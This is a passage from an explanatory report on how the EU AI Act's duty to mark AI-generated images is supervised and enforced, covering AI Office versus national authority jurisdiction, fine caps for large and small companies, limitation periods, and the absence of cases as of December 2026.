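The AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It is also solely responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Exceptions, such as AI in products that EU safety laws cover, rarely matter for marking. National market surveillance authorities supervise the remaining providers.

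ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat fall under the AI Office because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral built them on their own models. A start-up that sells an image app based on OpenAI's model falls under a national authority. The provider of a music generator might also fall under a national authority, even if it trained the model itself, because a model that only makes music may be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

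This division could leave the systems least likely to mark their images with the weakest supervision. In the 2025 survey, systems that relied on other companies' models were much less likely to do so, and national authorities supervise most of them. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was 2 August 2025.

Some member states have made progress since then. The Polish digital ministry's AI office began work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December deadline. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations within a set time, order them to stop using a system, and fine them.

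The duty is also difficult to enforce against providers outside the EU. Leaving aside the systems on Hugging Face, only three of the 40 image generators in the 2025 survey had a provider in an EU country. The law covers foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU, but an authority may struggle to collect a fine from a small app developer with no European office. Restricting the app in the EU would probably be more effective.

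The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can request documents, test a system, and order the provider to fix it or withdraw it from the market. Since 2 August it has also had separate powers over providers of general-purpose models, including the power to fine them.

People can report suspected violations to the AI Office through a public complaints tool, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Outsiders will find it easier to complain about a missing detector than about a missing text watermark, because only someone with the right detector can check for the watermark. Employees could be better sources on whether a company has switched off its watermark for some types of output.

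### Fines and time limits

For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. A large company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million.

For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum fine, so an app developer with a turnover of €4 million would pay no more than €120,000. Jarovsky notes that this lower cap also applies to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger than medium-sized firms, if they break the marking duty. It does not cover their violations of the ban on nudifiers. Read literally, the rule for small companies means that a start-up with no turnover cannot be fined, because its cap would be 3% of zero, and the only serious threat to it would be an order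 to withdraw the product.

The AI Office may still be able to fine a large provider even if it is slow to start. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules for the AI Office's procedures. Six types of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. For a violation that ended in December 2026, the limit would expire in December 2031 but could be extended to December 2036. The draft would also let companies under investigation see the case file only through outside advisers.

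By 5 December, three days after the transition period ended, news outlets had reported no compliance check, complaint or proceedings over the marking duty. This is unsurprising, because authorities usually ask for information before they announce a case, and complaints need not be public. Common technical standards for marking were still in preparation on 2 December, according to 凤凰网, so a provider with no marks or no detector would be a much easier first case than one whose watermark works only some of the time.
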